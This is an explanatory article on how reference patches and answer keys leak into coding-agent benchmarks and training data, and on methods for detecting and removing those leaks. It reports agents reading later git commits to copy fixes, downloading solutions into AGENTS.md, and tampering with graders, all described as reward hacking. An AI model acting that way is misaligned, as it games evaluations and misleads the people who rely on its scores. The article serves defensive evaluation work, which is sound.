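# How reference solutions leak into agent training data and benchmark scores, and how to detect and prevent it

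## What a reference solution is and where it can leak

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to work on software. It reads files, runs commands, edits code and checks the results until it submits a change. Companies and researchers often test and train these agents on bugs that human developers have already fixed. Such bugs are convenient because the project's tests can show whether a new fix works. The drawback is that a fix already exists, usually in public.

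A task's reference solution is its known answer. For a bug in a code repository (a project's files and their change history), it is the developers' own fix, which the literature calls the reference patch or gold patch. A patch is a file that lists the lines to remove and add. A leak is any route by which content of the reference solution reaches an agent that should be working without it. On a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, a leak raises scores without any gain in skill. In training data, it can teach a model to write down conclusions it had no grounds for, or to go looking for the answer.

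### From a merged pull request to a task

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern that most later benchmarks of this kind follow. It draws on GitHub, a site where users report bugs in "issues" and developers propose changes in "pull requests", which a project's maintainers merge if they accept them. The team collected about 93,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept as candidates the 11,407 that had been merged, resolved an issue and changed the project's test files.

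A script then split each pull request into a test patch, containing changes to files with a test-related word in their path, and a reference patch, containing everything else. Each task starts from the base commit, the saved state of the repository to which the pull request applied. To check a candidate, the team installed the project at that commit, added the new tests, ran them, applied the reference patch and ran the tests again. A test that fails the first time and passes the second is a fail-to-pass test. One that passes both times is a pass-to-pass test, which guards against repairs that break something else. The team discarded candidates that had no fail-to-pass test or would not install or run, leaving 2,294 tasks. The median task has a fix of about 15 lines in a single function, one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

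The task django__django-11099 has all these parts in a few lines. Django, a framework for building websites, checked usernames against the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, which should allow only letters, digits and a handful of other characters. Grosse, in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, pointed out that in Python the closing `$` also matches just before a final newline, so a username with a newline at the end gets through. The report included a remedy, the pattern `\A[\w.@+-]+\Z`, for both of Django's username validators. The developer who took up the ticket found that `^` and `\A` behave alike here, went back to `^` and kept only the `\Z`. The merged fix makes the same change in two places:

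```
-    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+$'
+    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+\Z'
```

Django's tests check each validator against a list of names it should accept and a list it should reject. In Debian's *test_validators.py*, a copy of the test file from a later release, both lists of bad names include one with a trailing newline. Those two tests fail with the old pattern, which accepts the name, and pass with `\Z`. The file also tests password rules, which the fix does not affect, so those tests should pass both before and after it.

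### What the solver sees and what the grader keeps

An agent attempting this task receives Grosse's report and the Django repository as it stood before the fix. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) lists the rest of the record as material for evaluation only: the reference patch, the test patch, and the names of the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests. In the set-up described on Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, the agent also has a command line and file editors, and its prompt states the issue and the token budget.

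After the agent finishes, the grader restores the base commit, adds the hidden tests, applies the agent's patch and runs all the tests. A task counts as resolved only if every listed test passes, and the resolve rate is the share of tasks resolved.

Nothing in the data enforces this separation. In a copy of SWE-bench Verified on Hugging Face, each task is one row, with the issue text, reference patch, test patch and test names in neighbouring columns. Another column holds "hints", which are comments from the developers' discussion. The harness is the software that builds the model's prompt, runs its commands and returns the results, and whoever writes it chooses which columns the model gets. Training sets can have the same layout. One on Hugging Face, with tasks from hundreds of GitHub accounts, also stores the problem statement, the patch and both lists of tests together.

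The main benchmarks in this family are:

- SWE-bench (2023): the original 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects.
- SWE-bench Verified (2024): 500 of those tasks, which software developers checked for clear wording and fair tests. OpenAI, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), gave up reporting scores on it.
- SWE-bench Multilingual: 300 tasks in programming languages other than Python, by the count in Hugging Face's *SWE-bench* collection.
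- SWE-bench Pro: longer tasks from the company Scale AI, 731 of them public. OpenAI, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% are broken and withdrew its earlier recommendation of the benchmark.

### How agents learn from such tasks

The oldest method is to train a model to imitate the fix itself. Jimenez and colleagues trained SWE-Llama on pairs of issues and pull requests from 37 other Python projects. Given an issue and the relevant files, the model learned to produce the reference patch. To avoid overlap with the benchmark, the team took no training data from its 12 projects.

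Agents need more than patches to imitate, so builders train them on trajectories, which are full records of individual runs, including the task text, reasoning, actions and results. A teacher model works through the tasks, and a student model learns to predict each of the teacher's steps from the prefix, which is everything before that step. The student learns habits such as which file to open first or what to conclude from an error message. If the teacher had the fix in advance, nothing in the prefix will justify some of its steps, but the student will still learn to take them.

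In rejection sampling, the builder generates several runs per task, tests each final patch and trains only on the runs that passed. This filter removes failures, but it also raises the share of lookups, the runs in which an agent retrieved the fix from files, history or the network. Suppose that in 20 runs out of 100 the agent looks up the fix and always passes, while in the other 80 it works out its own fix and passes 30% of the time. The filter keeps 44 runs, and almost half are lookups. On a harder task, where the agent's own fixes pass 5% of the time, the filter keeps 24 runs and five in six are lookups. The filter therefore does the most harm on hard tasks, which are the ones builders most want good examples for.

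In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task and receives a reward for each. In the simplest case, the reward is 1 if all the required tests pass and 0 if any fails. Training then makes the steps of rewarded attempts more likely. This can lead to reward hacking, which NIST, the US standards institute, describes as a model settling on an unintended solution that gets a high reward. A model could easily learn to look up the fix, since doing so may take only a few commands and gets the full reward.

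### Why a passing test says nothing about origin

Neither the filter nor the reward depends on how the agent produced its final patch. Let τ be a trajectory and p(τ) the patch at its end. The reward R(τ) is 1 if p(τ) passes every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test, and 0 otherwise. Since R depends on τ only through p(τ), two runs that end in the same patch get the same reward.

An agent can reach the Django task's two-line fix in several ways. It can work from the issue, as in a run that *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) summarises. That agent searched for the validators file, read the pattern in both classes, changed it and wrote a small script to check that a trailing newline no longer got through. An agent with a network connection could find the corrected lines in Django's current documentation. The fix may also be in the repository's own history, if the builder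 left later commits in place. A model may also remember the fix. In OpenAI's tests, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced both changed lines from a prompt that identified the task only by its number.

Comparing the agent's patch with the reference helps little when the fix is this short. A programmer who knows about `\Z` and wants the smallest possible edit will write exactly the merged lines without having seen them. An agent that copies Grosse's suggestion word for word will write `\A`, which passes the tests but differs from the reference. Evidence of the patch's origin has to come from the trajectory or the environment, and even a trajectory can be ambiguous. The agent in the summarised run identified the right fix when it first looked at the file, but it may have taken the fix from Grosse's report, worked it out, or known it already.

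### The routes

| Route | How the fix gets through | Who causes it | What it distorts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task text | The issue, or extra text written for the task, contains the fix or details of it | The person who reported the bug, or the builder who added the text | Both training and scores |
| Harness additions | The prompt includes hints, file names or summaries that come from the reference patch or later discussion | Whoever configures the harness | Both |
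| Repository history | Later commits, branches or tags contain the fix, and the agent reads them | The builder who left them in, and the agent that looks | Both |
| Machine and network | A newer installed copy of the project, a website or a dataset host has the corrected code | Whoever runs the environment, and the agent that looks | Both |
| Trajectories written with the patch in view | The teacher knows the fix and takes steps that the prefix does not support | The builder of the training data | Training |
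| Memorisation | The model learned the fix from public code or from the benchmark itself | The model's developer | Scores, and also training if the model serves as a teacher |

Even a fragment of the reference patch can help. Jimenez and colleagues tested this with an "oracle" condition, in which the prompt contained exactly the files that the patch edits. Claude 2 resolved 4.8% of tasks in this condition, against 1.96% when an ordinary text search picked the files. It resolved 5.9% when the prompt also left out all code more than 15 lines away from the edits. Some of the gain probably came from removing irrelevant code, which these early models handled badly. But finding where the fix goes is a large part of many repairs, so a harness that supplies the location gives away part of the answer.

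People disagree about where the first route begins. Brand and Denain consider suggested fixes like Grosse's a normal part of bug reports, not a flaw in the benchmark. That seems right if the score should measure how well an agent handles real reports, but less so if it should measure how well the agent finds a fix unaided. Text that a benchmark builder adds is harder to defend as realistic. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* objects that the "requirements" in SWE-bench Pro tasks often describe details of the reference patch that no test checks.

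Agents have found fixes in the later git history of SWE-bench Verified repositories. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro after some models copied solutions in the same way. Whether the agent knew it was doing something wrong does not matter for the measurement. NIST likewise judges cheating in evaluations by what the evaluator intended to measure. The same standard covers memorisation, where the model may have made no choice.

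### Weak tests and tampering

Two other faults inflate scores and are easy to confuse with leakage. One is a weak test, which accepts a wrong patch. *SWE-ABS* (2026) gives an example from astropy, a Python library for astronomy. A file reader should have accepted the marker "NO" in any mix of upper and lower case, as it does with the reference patch. A variant that recognises only "NO" and "no" still passes every existing test, because none of them uses "No". No solution leaked in that case, and a better test would fix the problem. It would not catch a leak, though, because a copied reference patch is correct and would pass too.

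Tests can also be too strict. In the task pylint-4551, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions. An agent that fixes the issue but gives the function another name fails. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to screen out such tasks by looking for import errors in the test logs, but this one remained in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI audited 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found overly strict tests in 35.5% of them. A leaked or remembered fix helps most on tasks like these, because it supplies arbitrary details that skill alone would not. A pass on such a task is therefore a reason to check how the agent got those details.

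The other fault is tampering with the grader, where the agent edits the tests or the scoring code so that a bad patch passes. NIST recounts that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has seen models do this as well as fetch existing answers. The two faults need different remedies, because deleting later commits from a repository does not protect the scoring code, and a locked grader will still pass a copied fix. SWE-bench has some protection against tampering because the grader adds its own tests after the agent has stopped work. Epoch AI also tells the model not to modify the tests, but for a more ordinary reason. If an agent renames a method and updates the tests to match, its code may be sound but would still fail the original tests.

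## Keeping the answer out of the task statement and the prompt

The core of an agent's prompt is the task statement. This is usually a user's issue, but sometimes a language model or someone working for the benchmark's builder writes it. The harness then adds instructions and sometimes other material. The fix can leak into the task statement, whoever wrote it, or into anything the harness adds.

### Fixes that users suggest in the issue

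An early study, *SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan et al., 2024), examined how the SWE-agent harness running GPT-4, then the top entry on SWE-bench's leaderboard, had solved its tasks. The benchmark's records marked 286 tasks as resolved, and the team kept the 251 whose logs showed that every test had passed. Three team members independently compared each of SWE-agent's patches with the reference patch and read the issue and its discussion. The whole team settled disagreements.

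In 82 of the 251 cases, or 32.67%, they found the solution in the issue or in the comments below it. They put another 78 passes down to weak tests. That left 91 patches, which is 3.97% of the benchmark's 2,294 tasks, against the 12.47% on the leaderboard. (The paper also gives 5.49%. That figure seems to come from subtracting the 160 suspect patches from all 286, which counts 35 unchecked patches as correct.)

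The count has a serious flaw because Aleithan and colleagues assumed that models receive the comments along with the issue. SWE-bench's maintainers have said that leaderboard entries may not use the "hints" column, which holds the comments. An agent that followed this rule never saw fixes that appeared only in the comments, and the published totals do not separate those cases from the rest. The team also misjudged at least one of the agent's patches, in a task about reversing one of Django's set types. They marked it wrong because it reversed a dictionary's keys while the developers had reversed the dictionary itself, but the two give the same result in Python.

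Part of the finding holds up, because some issues do contain their own solutions. Issue 16669 in sympy, a symbolic mathematics library, includes the exact code that resolves it in the body of the report, where every agent reads it. Other issues do the same, though 32.67% is best read as an upper limit on how many. The figure also doesn't show how much the suggestions helped. On the full benchmark, the team screened only successes, and if a third of the failed tasks also came with a suggested fix, the suggestions may have made little difference. The 3.97% figure is even harsher, since it counts every leaked task as one the agent would otherwise have failed.

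SWE-bench Verified still has the problem because its reviewers did not screen for suggested fixes. Aleithan and colleagues counted 37 leaked solutions among the agent's 112 successes there. This is again about a third, and the same doubt about comments applies.

Builders can drop tasks whose statements suggest a fix. Aleithan and colleagues did this in a replacement set built from issues filed between November 2023 and August 2024, and the same agent resolved 0.55% of it. The lower score is weak evidence of the effect of suggested fixes, because the new tasks also postdate the model's training and may be harder.

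Dropping tasks is hard to justify when few exist. *Longtail-SWE* (Dobrovolskii, Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026), a benchmark of 202 tasks in 13 less common programming languages, uses redaction instead. An auditing agent replaces implementation hints with a marker showing that something is missing, and leaves the rest of the issue alone. It made 113 such replacements across 56 tasks. Later repairs may add clarifications at the end of the statement but may not change the redacted text. The team also released the original issues, so anyone can run an agent on both versions and measure how much the hints help. That seems to me the best way to settle the dispute over whether suggested fixes belong in a benchmark, which has so far been an argument about realism.

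### Statements written from the patch

Many merged fixes have no linked issue. To use them, builders ask a language model to write the task statement, and they often show it the patch. Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) produced more than 120,000 training tasks this way in *SWE-rebench V2*, giving the model the patch and the developer's description of the pull request. *SWE-Lego* (2026) uses a similar method for bugs that its builders insert into working code. Its prompt contains the reference patch, the failing tests and the execution logs, and the model writes a bug report in the style of a human user.

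A user who reports a bug knows what they did and what went wrong. A model given the patch also has information about which function is at fault, why, and what code replaced the faulty lines. It will tend to use that information when asked to write a clear and specific report. Artificially inserted bugs are especially risky because the fix just reverses the insertion, so an accurate description of the bug also describes the fix.

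Badertdinov and colleagues anticipated that task statements could leak solutions, so they refined the prompt and filtered out suspicious statements. In an audit of 509 tasks, they found some leakage in 23.0% and an explicit solution in 2.4%. If those rates hold for all 120,000 tasks, more than 27,000 statements leak something, including about 2,900 that give the full solution.

One remedy is to change the instructions given to the model that writes the task statement. In *SWE-Hub* (2026), the model is told to act as a user, describe the error and supply a script that reproduces it. It still sees the code change that introduced the bug, so keeping the answer out of the statement depends on the model following these instructions.

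It is safer to withhold the reference patch from the model that writes the task statement. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gives this model the commit messages, the text of linked issues and pull requests, and all changes to the tests, but never the patch. The model must treat the tests as the only authority on what the code should do and name the public functions they import. It must describe behaviour and edge cases, add nothing that the tests do not cover, and never mention the tests. This removes the most direct source of leaks, but the solution can still leak through commit messages, where developers often explain their fix, and through test files, which contain many expected values.

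The remaining option is to filter the finished text. In *One to More, More to One*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite each pull request and issue into a task statement, then rejected any statement that exposed the path of a source or test file or any code that the patch adds. They exempted boilerplate because finding a line as common as `return None` in both the patch and the statement is not evidence of a leak. The filter takes little enough compute to run on tens of thousands of tasks.

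A rule against naming files or quoting code in the task statement works best on copied text. A statement for the Django username bug could follow the rule and still leave the agent almost nothing to work out, for example by saying "the pattern should end with an anchor that does not match before a final newline". The rule also works poorly for issues that users wrote themselves, since an error trace pasted into a genuine bug report lists source files.

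Models can also look for paraphrased leaks, but their findings need checking. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) had an agent compare the instructions of all 731 public SWE-bench Pro tasks with the tests and reference patches. Long lists of requirements were a useful warning sign because they often transcribed the patch. Software engineers reviewed every flag and rejected 26 claims of leakage, a higher rejection rate than for any other type of flag. Another 22 tasks were repaired or discarded mainly because their instructions leaked information.

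Those 22 tasks are 3% of the benchmark, far fewer than critics of its requirements lists might expect, but the engineers used a narrow definition. They allowed any behaviour that a test checks, even if the patch was the only place to learn of it.

### Statements that say too little

A builder who removes too much creates the opposite fault. The tests then check something that the agent had no way of knowing, as with the function name in the pylint task. *TestJack* (2026) offers a compact way to describe both faults. Let *T* be the behaviour that the tests check, *P* the behaviour that the statement requires, either outright or by implication from the project's documentation, and *G* the behaviour of the reference solution. In a sound task,

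*T* ⊆ *P* ⊆ *G*.

In a well-specified task, the tests check only behaviour that the task statement requires, and the reference solution does everything the statement requires plus some incidental things. The statement is too sparse if the tests check behaviour it doesn't specify, and too detailed if it requires incidental choices from the reference solution or describes the code itself.

*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) gives a clear example of a task statement with too little detail. A user reports that a program crashes when someone enters a year outside the permitted range. The developers' fix returns the text "0-0-0" instead, and the tests pass only if the program returns exactly that text. The issue doesn't mention it, so an agent could stop the crash in several other sensible ways and still fail the tests.

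A simple rule in *PAIChecker* (2026) flags a task when a test asserts a fixed value, the reference patch introduces that value as a new constant, and the value does not appear word for word in the issue.

Other mismatches need judgement. In one sympy task, the issue describes a missing zero root, but the developers fixed several other problems in the same pull request and tested those too. For such cases, *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) uses a model as a judge and shows it only the statement and the tests, because seeing the reference patch could make an arbitrary detail look obvious. The judge's scale runs from tests that check the described behaviour almost word for word, through tests that accept only one of several valid choices, to tests that check how the developers happened to write the fix.

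Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ARCTIC-SWE*, took the other approach and gave their judge everything. They pooled 21,099 tasks from three public training sets. The usual test runs before and after the reference patch eliminated 3,238 tasks and left 17,861. Then an agent built on the model Qwen3.8-27B received the issue, the tests, the patch and a command line, and answered three questions in order:

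1. Does the reference patch fix the issue?
2. Do the tests grade what the issue asks for?
3. Does the issue state what the tests demand?

For the second question, the agent wrote alternative patches and ran them through the same scorer that training would use, rather than relying on reading. In 5,351 tasks, a plausible but wrong patch earned full reward. The agent rejected 9,379 tasks because the tests did not match the issue and 926 because the patch did not fix it. Another 56 dropped out for other reasons. Of the 7,500 tasks that remained, 6,267 kept their original issue and 1,233 got a rewritten one that states what the tests already grade. The agent could change only the issue, so it could not save a task by changing its tests.

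This is also patch-aware writing, because the agent that rewrites the issue can see the fix. The 1,233 new issues need the same leak checks as any other statement a model wrote from a patch.

The training results do not show whether the rewriting helped. Liu and colleagues trained a small model that resolved 62.0% of SWE-bench Verified after training on uncurated tasks from one of the three sets, and 65.0% after training on curated tasks from all three. Both runs resolved 38.3% of the original SWE-bench Pro. The runs used different source tasks, and the curation rejected far more issues than it rewrote.

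Estimates of how often task statements give too little information vary widely. The table also includes *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), which covers SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of the original benchmark.

| Source | Tasks | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* | SWE-bench Verified | Tests demand more than the statement gives | 23% |
| *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* | SWE-bench Pro, public tasks | The same | 35% |
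| *TestJack* | DeepSWE, a benchmark of long coding tasks | Underspecified prompts | 29 of 113 (26%) |
| Dan and colleagues | SWE-bench Pro, public tasks | Tasks repaired or discarded mainly for an unstated requirement | 141 of 731 (19%) |
| *Patch correctness in automated program repair* | SWE-bench Lite | Issues that lack needed information | 10.0% |
| Liu and colleagues | Three pooled training sets | Otherwise sound tasks whose issue needed rewriting | 1,233 of 17,861 (6.9%) |

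Much of the spread comes from differences in definitions. The last row is low because the agent had already removed most mismatched tasks before the third question. The two SWE-bench Pro figures differ partly because a model produced one, while the other counts each task only once, under its main defect.

### Adding a requirement without giving the fix

The information added to fix an underspecified task statement usually comes from the tests or the patch. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* points out that added requirements change the task, so builders should report where those requirements came from.

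Dan and colleagues told their engineers that if the reference patch adds a behaviour that a hidden test checks, the instruction must state the behaviour but not how the patch implements it. When a test checked how the developers had written the code, no instruction could describe what was tested without revealing the implementation, so the team discarded the task.

One of their repairs applies this rule to a task in the code of the email service Tutanota. The original instruction was to update the try-catch block around `aes256Decrypt` in the function `decrypt`. A try-catch block runs some code and handles errors it raises, so the instruction revealed the function to edit, the line within it and the kind of change to make. The repaired version requires that when the encryption library raises its `CryptoError`, the rest of the application receives the application's own `CryptoError`. The part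 that handles login credentials then converts this to a `KeyPermanentlyInvalidatedError`.

To turn the first version into the second, a writer can ask whether code outside the changed function could detect each detail. The writer would remove the mention of a try-catch block in `decrypt`, which other code cannot detect, and keep the error names, because other code can detect which type of error it receives. The names are also necessary because two different errors share the name `CryptoError`, and a solver who did not know this might conclude that nothing was wrong.

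The writer can then check that a different design would still meet the requirement. Here, a programmer could meet it by converting the error in a wrapper around the whole encryption library, without changing `decrypt`. Like any useful requirement, the new sentence still narrows the search somewhat, because it shows that the problem lies in how errors pass between parts of the program.

To check that a repaired instruction was sufficient, Dan and colleagues gave it to a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch. They released the edit only if that engineer's code passed the hidden tests. One repaired task asks for a list of the applications installed on a Mac. The tests required the name "Sample", but agents reported "Sample.app", and no system had solved the task. After the team added that the suffix should be removed, all five systems they compared solved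 it.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* describes a similar check with models as the solvers. When two models both failed a task, other models looked for behaviour that the tests required but the task statement didn't mention. In a later review, 22.7% of the statements were rewritten. Some tasks that no model solved had no such omissions, and the builders kept 575 of these as hard but fair.

A blind attempt shows only that a task statement contains enough information. A statement that gave the patch line by line would pass even more easily, so every repaired statement also needs a check that it doesn't give away the solution. Dobrovolskii and colleagues build part of this into their process. They require clarifications to keep the reference implementation undisclosed, and they have solvers start again from the new text whenever the wording changes.

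### Answers that the harness adds

Even if the task statement doesn't reveal the answer, the rest of the prompt can. In repository repair, the leak is likely to come from the dataset columns stored alongside the issue. *SWE-Next* (2026), which builds training tasks from real repositories, describes a harness that by default keeps the lists of fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests out of the prompt. Test names are often descriptive, and one that mentioned a trailing newline, for example, would point directly to the Django bug.

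The best-documented incidents involve answer keys and test files for command-line tasks and programming contests. The harness delivers these in the same way as it delivers reference patches in repository repair.

Terminal-Bench 2 is a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents. Its leaderboard accepts results from companies that run their own harnesses, and the Terminal-Bench team has described problems with three of them.

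The company QuantFlow uploaded each task's test folder along with its agent, Pilot, which read the tests in 415 of 429 traces. According to Terminal-Bench, QuantFlow said this happened by accident when it adapted its internal testing code for the submission. That may well be true, but the score still came from an agent that could see what the grader would check. The Terminal-Bench team removed the entry and invited QuantFlow to resubmit.

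OpenBlock's OB-1 agent contained encrypted solutions in its program. Because they were encrypted, their presence is hard to explain as an accident. The team took the entry down, and OpenBlock apologised publicly.

ForgeCode is harder to classify because accounts differ on whether its harness supplied the answers or its agent found them. It used AGENTS.md, the usual file for notes that a coding agent reads before it starts. The auditors who uncovered the case with Meerkat, a trace-searching tool, held the harness responsible because it loaded AGENTS.md files containing answers into the model's prompt. Terminal-Bench's account puts more weight on the agent, which begins each task by writing this file and on multiple occasions downloaded the solution from the internet and pasted it in.

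The benchmark team's handling of ForgeCode reflects this uncertainty. It lists ForgeCode under cheating, which it defines as something a submitter does, but it applied the penalty for reward hacking and rescored the affected trials to 0. Discounting those trials lowers ForgeCode's score from 81.8% to about 71.7%. The dispute matters more for prevention than for the score, because cutting off the internet would stop an agent from downloading answers but wouldn't remove a file supplied by the harness.

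These corrections are separate from repairs to the tasks themselves. Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks and fixed them in version 2.1 (*Benchmarks as Software*). Scores then rose by as much as 12 percentage points, so defective tasks sometimes caused low scores on the old version.

Solutions can also end up in the prompt by accident. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) ranks agents on many benchmarks, including 307 problems from the USA Computing Olympiad (USACO). One agent had a retrieval step that looked up solved problems similar to the current one and added them to the prompt as worked examples. For 107 of the 307 problems, it added the full solution to the problem the model was supposed to solve. This mistake is easy to make because the closest match to any problem is the problem itself, so a retrieval step has to exclude the current task from its search.

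### Comparing the prompt with the patch

A builder can catch most of these leaks by comparing what the model received with the reference patch:

1. Save every request exactly as the harness sends it, after it has filled in templates, loaded files and retrieved examples. The template alone would not have revealed the HAL fault. Record which component supplied each passage.
2. List what the patch contributes: the lines it adds, the paths of the files it edits, and any names or fixed values that do not occur in the repository at the base commit. Leave out boilerplate such as lone brackets and common imports.
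3. Search the first request for each item, ignoring differences in spacing. Search later requests only in text that the harness inserted, because an agent that solves the task will write some of the same code itself.
4. Review each match by hand and decide what to do from where it came from, as in the table below.
5. Read a random sample of prompts with no matches, with the patch alongside, to look for paraphrased leaks. If *n* such prompts contain no leak, the true rate among the unmatched prompts is probably below 3/*n*, so 100 clean prompts still allow for a rate of about 3%.
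6. After rewriting a statement, repeat the search and have someone who has not seen the patch attempt the task.

| Where the match comes from | What to do |
|---|---|
| A name that the tests import, or a value they require | Keep it, since the task would be unfair without it, and record that it is there |
| Code that a user suggested in the original issue | Keep or redact it, by the same rule for every task, and report the rule |
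| A path, location or piece of new code in text that a builder or model wrote | Rewrite the passage as behaviour, or drop the task |
| Retrieved text, loaded files or other material from the harness | Fix the harness and discard the affected runs |

For tasks without a patch, the comparison uses the answer key instead. It would have exposed the solutions in HAL's prompts and in ForgeCode's AGENTS.md. It could also have exposed OB-1's encrypted solutions, because a harness has to decrypt a solution before the model can read it. It would have missed Pilot's tests, which the agent opened as files during the run.

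In the Django task, a search for the complete added line finds nothing, because the merged fix adds the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+\Z` while Grosse's report suggests `\A[\w.@+-]+\Z`. A search for new names also fails, because the patch introduces none. The longest stretch the two patterns share is 11 characters, which a filter for long copied passages would ignore. For a fix this short, the builder has to compare the removed line with the added one, see that only the ending changed from `$` to `\Z`, and search for `\Z`. This finds a match in the user's own words, so the second row of the table applies.

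## Removing the answer from the repository, the machine and the network

Keeping the fix out of the prompt does little good if the agent can find it in its working environment. That environment is usually a container image, a saved copy of a small Linux system with the repository, the packages it needs and ordinary command-line tools. To prevent this, the builder blocks open network access and removes newer copies of the code and future history, meaning commits, tags and other repository objects dated after the task's starting point.

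### The flaw in SWE-bench's git history

In September 2025, Kahn, Kreuk and colleagues reported on SWE-bench's issue tracker that agents working on SWE-bench Verified could read commits made after the version of the code they were given. In one run, Claude 4 Sonnet was working on pytest-6202, a small bug in how the testing tool pytest prints test names. It ran `git log --all`, which lists the commits on every branch and tag instead of only those leading to the current state. It found the later commit that fixed the bug, wrote that newer versions of pytest had already solved the problem, and concluded that version 5.2.4 needed the same fix.

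To keep agents from finding the fix in later commits, SWE-bench's code removed the "remote", the stored address of the project's copy on GitHub. Git then has no stored address to download from, but a full clone already contains every commit up to the day it was made, and the tags for later releases still lead to the later commits.

The SWE-bench team replied that the flaw had affected a tiny fraction of agents in a tiny fraction of their runs, and that only recent models had begun to exploit it. The team based this estimate on a quick search and had no automatic way to check old trajectories. The estimate may have been right for the agents of 2025, but newer agents exploit the flaw much more often. Liu and colleagues gave Qwen3.8-27B 60 trials on SWE-bench Pro with history and network open. The agent took the fix commit from the git log in 17 trials and fetched source code over the network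 in 7, with some overlap. When both routes were closed, their audit found no lookups.

The repair removes future repository history from the benchmark's images. The team did further cleanup in early 2026, according to Jain in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. He also found that his company, Cursor, was still using images it had copied before the repair, so "SWE-bench Verified" can refer to images with or without that history, depending on when someone downloaded them.

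### Where a repository can hold the fix

Git stores file contents, directory listings and commits as objects, and identifies each by a hash, a long string computed from its content. References are names that point to commits. Checking out the base commit changes the files an agent sees in the working folder, but all of these can still lead to the fix:

- **Branches** are names that move forward as developers commit. In the training images that Liu and colleagues examined, the `main` branch was typically thousands of commits ahead of the task's starting point.
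- **Tags** are fixed names, mostly for releases. Any release made after the fix normally includes it.
- **Remote references** record where the branches on GitHub stood at the last download.
- **Reflogs** are local diaries of where each reference used to point. They also stop git from deleting the commits they mention.
- **Unreachable objects** are commits and files that no reference or reflog leads to. Git keeps them on disk until a cleanup deletes them, and anyone who knows a hash, or asks git to list every object, can read them.

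Developers often copy a fix to the maintenance branch of an older release, so the same fix may also exist under several commit hashes. Deleting only the commit named in the dataset would then leave the other copies in the repository.

### Three ways to clean the history

*Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the cleaning script that comes with the Scale-SWE training set. The script checks out the base commit, saves the current files as a new "pre-agent" commit, and deletes remote references and tags. It also purges the reflogs, several files that record recent positions, and the file in which git packs references together.

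These steps remove most of the pointers to the fix. But the description mentions neither local branches nor pruning, the step that deletes unreachable objects. If a local `main` branch survives, `git log --all` still lists the later commits. If the branch is gone, those commits may remain on disk as unreachable objects.

Scale-SWE stores the cleaning commands in a field of each task record, for the harness to run when it enters the container. A harness that ignores this field leaves the repository uncleaned.

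Liu and colleagues go further in *ARCTIC-SWE*, where the order of the steps matters:

1. Detach the working copy from its branch, so that deleting the branch does no damage.
2. Delete every reference, whether git stores it in its own file or packed with others.
3. Remove every remote.
4. Expire all reflogs, which would otherwise keep the later commits alive.
5. Run git's garbage collection with immediate pruning, which deletes the objects that nothing leads to any more.

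This keeps the commits that came before the bug report. A developer would normally have these and could use them to learn why a line of code looks as it does. Grading still works because the reference patch comes from the dataset and the agent's starting commit remains in the repository.

Liu and colleagues allow any of these steps to fail without stopping the run, since a slow garbage collection shouldn't kill it. A failed cleaning could then go unnoticed, so they require that no references or remotes remain afterwards. With this check, they found that an earlier training run had gone 240 steps without the cleaning, which is serious because a model in training learns to use an open history. If only the garbage collection fails, the repository passes this check but still contains the fix, so the builder should also look for the fix commit itself.

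The simplest method is to discard the old Git history. Jain deletes the `.git` folder, starts a new repository with a single commit, and restores the original history only for scoring. *RepoClean* (2026), a benchmark on removing obsolete code, does much the same from a fresh copy of the files. It also gives all files the same timestamp, because a recent date could show an agent which files the benchmark's builders had altered. *VulnBump* (2026), which tests agents on replacing vulnerable dependencies, uses a clone of depth 1, which downloads only the chosen commit, so there are no later objects to delete.

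A single-commit repository can't leak the answer through its history, but the agent also loses the earlier commits it could legitimately use. Some software needs git history to build correctly. Pytest, for example, gets its version number from git tags at build time, so rebuilding it without tags can produce the wrong version or fail.

To keep the project's earlier history without later commits, a builder can create an empty repository and fetch only the base commit and its ancestors. Git then copies nothing that came later, so there is no pruning step that could fail. This seems better for most tasks than keeping a single commit, but a single commit is safer when the earlier history already contains the answer, for instance because developers fixed the bug once and then reverted the fix.

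### Which images were clean

| Images | State of the history | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, current | Future history removed | Liu and colleagues |
| SWE-bench Verified and its relatives, copied before the repair | Future history present | Jain |
| SWE-bench Pro, original version | Fix commit present | Liu and colleagues |
| Most of the training sets behind *ARCTIC-SWE* | Full clones, not pruned | Liu and colleagues |
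| SWE-bench Multilingual, non-Python projects | Fix commits present | Zheng and colleagues |

The last row comes from Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026), whose benchmark, *Claw-SWE-Bench*, compares general-purpose harnesses. They inspected its containers by hand and found that the image-building code removed future history only for Python repositories. For other languages it removed only the remote, repeating the original mistake. Some task descriptions also mentioned a pull request number, which an agent could use to find the right commit.

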